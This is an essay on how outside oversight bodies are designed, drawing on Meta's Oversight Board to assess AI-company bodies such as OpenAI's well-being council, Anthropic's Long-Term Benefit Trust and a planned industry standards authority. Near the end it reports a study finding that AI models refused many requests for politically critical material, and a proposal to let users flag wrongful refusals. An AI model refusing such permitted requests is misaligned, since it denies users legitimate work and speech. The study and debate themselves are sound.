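Meta did not consult the Board before relaxing its hate speech rules. Michael McConnell, a Stanford law professor and Board co-chair, said the change "came as a surprise to us" (Hetzner, 2025, *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision to relax hate speech*). Engadget later reported that Meta had not consulted the Board about the wider policy shift either, and that Zuckerberg had reportedly pushed for it himself after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect.

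The Board's first response was mild. In a joint statement, McConnell and three colleagues said they looked forward to working with Meta to understand the changes. Speaking only for himself, McConnell said the timing looked like "buckling to political pressure". In April 2025, the Board as a whole publicly rebuked Meta over the changes and urged the company to consider their "potential adverse effects".

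Meta had never accepted a duty to consult the Board, so it had not broken one. The charter and bylaws let Meta choose when to ask the Board for a policy opinion. Axon's board, though purely advisory, had a stronger written right to hear about new plans.

The change also affected the Board's binding rulings, because the Board judges posts mainly by Meta's own policies and values. If Meta loosens a rule, a post that the Board would have ordered down before may now be allowed. The Board also draws on international human rights law, so it can still criticise the new rule. But it cannot order Meta to restore the old one, so Meta can obey every ruling and still get the result it wants by changing its rules.

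Meta later consulted the Board on a major product, asking how it should expand its user-written notes to other countries, and the Board accepted the request. But Meta had already dropped its American fact-checkers by then. If a board is meant to influence large decisions, the company must be required to consult it on rule changes, even if the board's rulings on individual cases are binding.

### Paying for the next year

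Meta announced a first payment of $130 million when it set up the trust in 2019. In 2022 it promised another $150 million, which the Oversight Board said could be used only for the trust's purpose. In 2024 Meta pledged at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

By April 2026, Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly for the year, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying altogether after 2028, according to unnamed sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. The sources also said that staff were expecting another round of layoffs. A Meta spokesperson told Engadget that "nothing has changed" and pointed to the company's commitment through 2028. Engadget's own source said that Meta had so far paid only half of the money for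 that year, which was already a smaller sum.

In late May, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed more money to secure the Board's work through 2028, and would keep referring hard cases and replying to recommendations. Carozza did not give the amount. Reuters reported $13 million, less than half of what Meta had pledged for a single year in 2024. It is unclear whether this includes the unpaid half of the 2028 money or is in addition to it.

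The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot withdraw money already in it, even if a Board ruling angers Zuckerberg. Meta can swap the trust's assets for others only if the trustees agree that they are worth the same. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining assets go to organisations that protect free expression, which Meta helps choose.

Future payments are not protected in this way. Apart from certain insurance premiums, nobody has to add money to the trust. The trustees can recommend a further payment, but Meta can refuse it in its "sole and absolute discretion".

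The trust does not ensure that Meta keeps referring cases either. Platformer's sources said that Meta's referrals of cases and policy questions had slowed in recent months. If they stopped, users' appeals would still give the Board plenty to do, but it would lose the questions Meta finds hardest, where its advice is most likely to make a difference.

Still, advance funding gave the Oversight Board time that Twitter's council, which Twitter ended with one email, did not have. The warning about funding after 2028 became public more than two and a half years before the money was due to run out, long enough to negotiate, look for other funders and protest publicly.

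A company could remove the problem altogether by paying for a permanent fund. A fund that spent 4 percent of its value each year would need about $750 million to provide $30 million a year, and few companies would give that much to their own critics. Paying several years ahead on a rolling basis is cheaper. Each year the company would pay for a later year, so a decision to stop would have no effect until the money already paid ran out. The contract should set the amounts from the start, because Meta's payments have shrunk even though it has never taken any money back.

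### Is the Board independent?

Supporters can point to the Board's conduct. It chooses its own cases and new members, and it keeps criticising Meta, which funds it. Meta added money in May 2026, a year after the rebuke over fact-checking. In September the Board called Meta's rules for AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*), which is probably harsher language than advisers worried about their funding would have used.

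Meta has also let the Board's remit grow. The Board began with posts that Meta had removed, then added posts that Meta had left up, warning screens and the Threads app. In 2026 it started a trial of reviewing Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts. Such expansions are hard to reverse because the governing documents require Meta to get the consent of two-thirds of the members to change its own commitments in a way that removes an authority it has granted.

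Critics can accept all this and still object to the word "independent", because Meta writes the rules that the Board applies, decides which products it may look at, controls much of the information it sees, appoints its trustees and decides whether it will have money after 2028. They also complain that the Board is slow, since a ruling can take months and a post may have done its damage by then. This kind of review is also expensive. The Board had received more than $280 million by April 2026, or well over $1 million per decision, though this is a crude measure because the money also pays for the recommendations and some of it may be unspent.

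There is no good evidence that Meta cut the budget to punish the Board, which would be more worrying. Platformer attributed the cuts to changing priorities and the cost of building AI infrastructure, while Meta was handing more moderation to automated systems. Nick Clegg, the Board's strongest champion among Meta's executives, had also left the company in 2025. Cuts made for these reasons still have the same effect on the Board's work as cuts made to punish it.

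The Board's rulings seem independent, but its future depends on Meta, and members know this when they decide how hard to press the company. Outsiders can't tell whether this has ever led members to soften a recommendation. The mild joint statement of January 2025 is consistent with that, though members could equally have been cautious because they had only just learned about the changes.

### Working for other companies

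A second paying company would make the Board less dependent on Meta. The trust's purpose covers content on "one or more online platforms", so its founders left room for this. The Board has said it hoped other social media companies would set up similar oversight or use its own, but none had done so by its fifth anniversary.

The Board's interest has since moved to AI companies. Some have privately indicated that they would be open to working with it, according to Engadget's source. Carozza described the discussions in December 2025 as "really preliminary". No AI company has publicly said that it wants to take part.

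The trustees also need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement or form a new company. Meta has agreed to changes before, for example when the trust paid for a new organisation to settle content disputes in Europe. The Board began talks with Meta about AI companies in autumn 2025, but by April 2026 Meta had declined to move forward. According to Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026), the matter was still unresolved in late May. Meta has apparently not agreed since.

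Meta has some reason to hesitate, because board members have spent years learning confidential details of how its moderation systems work, and the new clients would be its competitors in AI. Confidentiality rules, or separate panels for each company, might resolve much of this concern. Platformer reported that the two sides were also considering separating completely, with the trust creating a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

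Anyone who copies this model should settle the question at the start, while the company still wants credit for creating an independent body. The founding documents could let the trustees take on other clients without the company's permission, provided they protect each client's secrets. Meta once promoted the idea of its Board working across the industry, but it kept the right to refuse permission.

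## Applying the tests to outside bodies at AI companies

No AI company has publicly signed up with the Oversight Board, but several have set up or are planning their own outside bodies. The four older cases suggest questions to ask about these bodies.

| Body | Power | Choice of members | Duty to consult | Duty to reply | Money | Who could end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's Trust and Safety Council (2016–2022) | Advice | Twitter | None | None | None of its own | Twitter | Twitter closed it by email |
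| Google's external advisory council (2019) | Advice | Google | None announced | None, though Google planned to publish summaries | None announced | Google | Google ended it after nine days |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board (2018–2022) | Advice | Axon at first, then the members had a say | Yes, on risky products | None known | Axon paid members and some staff costs | Axon, or the members by leaving | Nine members resigned and the board disbanded |
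| Meta's Oversight Board (2020–) | Binding decisions on posts, advice on rules | Meta and the co-chairs at first, now the Board | None | Yes, within 60 days | Irrevocable trust, but Meta decides whether to add more | Meta, slowly, by not paying | Still working, on less money |

### Six questions

Every column except the outcome can be turned into a question to ask about any outside body. The founder of such a body would decide its powers first, because a panel that issues orders needs different members and more money than one that gives advice.

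1. What can the body decide, and where can it only advise?
2. Who chooses the members, and who can remove them?
3. What must the company bring to the body before it decides or announces anything?
4. Which advice must the company answer in public, and how soon?
5. Who pays, and for how many years has the money already arrived?
6. Who can end the body, and what would that cost them?

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. These cover powers, members, money and the right to end the body fairly well. The duties to consult and to reply are not listed separately, though a founder could write them into the board's responsibilities, which in the paper include its rights. The two duties deserve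 separate questions because Twitter, Axon and Meta all ran into trouble after announcing changes without properly consulting their outside bodies.

Schuett and colleagues say an AI board could oversee model releases, help assess risks or give whistleblowers someone to contact. They also warn that a company's other teams may check risks less carefully if they come to rely on the board. The paper focuses mainly on accidents and misuse that could harm large numbers of people, so the board it describes would need more technical knowledge than a panel that reviews posts.

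### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. Hours later, Sam Altman, its chief executive, said on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

OpenAI's council can only advise. The company openly acknowledged this in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI chose the members itself and had already been consulting many of them informally. It looked for people with relevant knowledge of psychology, psychiatry, child development and how people use computers. But it did not say how long members would serve or who could remove them.

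OpenAI promised the council regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but no right to hear about a product before the public does. The council first met, in person, the week before Altman's post, so OpenAI could easily have asked it about erotica then. It is unclear whether anyone did, though the surprise among employees suggests not.

The council did get a briefing in January 2026, and all eight members objected to adult mode, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to use adult mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned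 to go ahead.

The members had good reason to worry about minors. At one point OpenAI's system for estimating age mistook about 12 percent of them for adults. With around 100 million under-age users a week, that error rate could have let in about 12 million. OpenAI told the Journal that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

OpenAI promised to keep "sharing what comes out of this work" but did not commit to answering particular pieces of advice. The public learned about the January objection from a newspaper. OpenAI's founding statement for the council does not mention a budget or pay for members, and nothing in it would stop OpenAI from closing the council by email, as Twitter did.

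### Did the council stop the erotica?

OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users. On 26 March it confirmed it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. There was still no launch date on 6 September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

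The council probably contributed to OpenAI's decision in March to drop the adult chatbot, but other pressures seem to have mattered more. OpenAI had carried on after the council objected unanimously in January. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* attributes the decision to concerns among employees and investors, and reports that OpenAI also had trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic content. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the advisers some of the credit. The company was also trying to shed side projects, as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) points out, and it shut down its video app Sora the same week.

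There is some evidence for a larger role. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI now wants to wait for long-term research, which it would not need to do if it were worried only about priorities. The Journal had also published the council's objection shortly before OpenAI shelved the plan, and investors almost certainly disliked the reference to a "sexy suicide coach". The council may have had more influence through the leak than through the briefing.

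OpenAI's council worked as a source of early warnings. Its members identified the main dangers before the launch and told the company about them plainly. But this was not oversight, because OpenAI could ignore the warning without having to explain why. The company could fix the worst gap with little effort by promising to show the council any feature that affects users' mental health before announcing it, and to publish a reply to the council's advice within a fixed time.

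### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to appoint directors. The Trust is supposed to hold the company to its mission, and its appointees now hold a majority on the board, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has a legal duty to balance its mission against profit.

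On paper, the trust has much more power than the Oversight Board. Directors can set a company's priorities and replace its senior executives, while the Oversight Board can't stop Meta from changing its speech rules. A duty to consult also matters less when the trust's appointees vote on the largest decisions.

That power may be weaker in practice. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts how OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he was "not consistently candid". He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors who want to overrule a popular chief executive need enough support from employees and investors to survive the reaction.

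The main criticism of Anthropic's trust is its secrecy. The trust agreement is not public, and shareholders keep what Yoshino and Lemos call "little-understood powers" to override the trust's decisions. Outsiders therefore can't tell which shareholders, or how many, would have to agree to override the trust or end the arrangement. Trustees serve one-year terms, compared with three years for Oversight Board members. Short terms give whoever controls renewals frequent chances to drop a difficult trustee.

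The secrecy matters when the company changes course. In February 2026 Anthropic largely removed a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. Anthropic's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The trustees may have agreed, or they may have objected and lost. The Oversight Board would probably have published an opinion on such a change, as it did when it rebuked Meta in 2025.

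Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing the agreement. It might have to withhold a few commercial details, but it would be hard to argue that the override rules are a trade secret.

### A standards body run by its members

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would cover several companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work needs a lot of computing power and world-class staff. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American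 brokers regulate themselves.

By late September the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had not set out its enforcement powers.

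This gap undermines the comparison with FINRA. American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could presumably leave.

Funding from several companies would solve one of the Oversight Board's problems, since no single company could cut off the authority's funding. But the companies under review would still pay for the reviews. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the same conflict of interest when developers choose their own safety auditors. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they judged the risks badly.

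Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them. Gomez has his own interest in the matter because he runs a smaller competitor, but his objection is sound. Three companies that write the testing rules could make them easy for themselves and expensive for everyone else. Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Nick Clegg, who championed the Oversight Board at Meta, has also criticised the idea of AI labs policing themselves.

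As of late September, the companies had not said publicly who would choose the authority's members or whether it would publish its findings. They can still settle both before the launch. The "cartel" charge will be much harder to sustain if smaller developers and people from outside the industry get seats with real votes.

### Advice from the Oversight Board

Members of Meta's Oversight Board spent much of 2026 telling AI companies how to set up outside oversight. Yoshino and Lemos, both members, want independent overseers from around the world, standards that a company cannot change for its own convenience, and openness about decisions. Their minimum requirements include irrevocable funding, published reasons for decisions, and fixed, staggered terms for members, who would be removable only for cause. They also want companies to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice.

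The demand for outside standards is a good addition to the six questions. Yoshino and Lemos give Meta's community standards and international human rights law as acceptable examples. Human rights law seems safer, because Meta can loosen its own standards, as it did in January 2025.

Their list has two gaps, both visible in the Board's history. It does not require companies to consult the body before changing the rules, and irrevocable funding does not guarantee future payments. The Just Security article, by one of the Board's founding members, has a better approach to funding. It proposes an industry-wide fund, so that no body depends on one company.

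In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Suzanne Nossel, another member, drew on her experience at the Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A company that accepts binding decisions likewise gives up some freedom before it is tempted. Nossel had earlier criticised the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, calling it "about vibes, not rights" in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. According to Yoshino and Lemos, her complaint was that the document lacks any enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights.

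On 1 October the Board published an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board clearly wants to oversee AI, and Bell (2026) wrote in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that it "is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta". The Board's earlier study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), examined whether AI models avoid political criticism. The models refused 34 percent of requests for politically critical material about restrictive jurisdictions and 14 percent of those about permissive ones.

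The Oversight Board's members know more than almost anyone about making a company obey outsiders. They also want the Board to do this work for AI companies, and the minimum terms they propose closely resemble its own charter. Companies should take their advice seriously but be slower to accept that the Board is the right body to carry it out.

### Posts and models

Meta can restore a post if the Oversight Board finds that it was wrongly removed, but a company may be unable to reverse the release of an AI model. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy them, and no ruling will recover the copies. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can still restrict or withdraw it. For that reason, Schuett and colleagues suggest this kind of controlled access, or releasing a smaller model first. But withdrawing a model does not undo a cyberattack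 already carried out with it.

A body that reviews models would therefore have to do so before release, when no user has complained and the public may not know the model exists, so it could not rely on appeals. The company would have to submit the model, allow a fixed period for review and give the body at least the power to delay the release.

Time would be a problem for an outside body reviewing a release, since the Oversight Board can take months to rule. But companies can delay releases. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI made that choice itself, though, and an outside body would matter most when the company wanted to go ahead with a release.

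Handling complaints about a chatbot's answers is closer to the Oversight Board's current work. An article in Lawfare proposes a button that would let users flag an answer for a court-like body, for example when a model refuses a request it should have accepted. The proposal's supporters think it would suit AI far better than the Oversight Board's approach.

The button would produce plenty of test cases, but restoring one answer helps only one user, because the model still refuses everyone else. The useful remedy is to change the model or its rules, which in Meta's system would be a recommendation that the company may decline. An AI company that copied the Board's division between binding rulings and advice would therefore give up very little control.

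### Who gets to look inside?

A member of the Oversight Board can read a disputed post, but someone judging whether a model is safe may need to test it before release and examine how the company trained it and what safeguards it uses. Few lawyers or human rights experts can do that, so a board would need technical evaluators with access to the model and to information about its training and safeguards.

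The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. No AI company should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it or make its pay depend on its findings. These terms are stricter than any of the four older bodies had. In November 2026 OpenAI began embedded assessments with four organisations, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

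A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over whether they had mishandled sensitive information and gone too far in their contacts with outsiders. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three replied that they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms, and that close contact with METR had been essential during an investigation.

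They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. That has not happened, but employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. A company that lets evaluators in should therefore give its staff written rules on what they can share, and let evaluators say publicly when it refuses them something.

Evaluators can find out what a model does, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should accept. The people who might help with that decision have mostly been organising separately. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four recent open letters on AI oversight, including the evaluators' letter and one from 84 signatories, mostly academics, civil society groups and technical experts from outside the West. Few people signed more than one. A company could bring the two groups together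 by giving evaluators access to the model and sending their findings to a more broadly chosen board with the power to delay the model's release.
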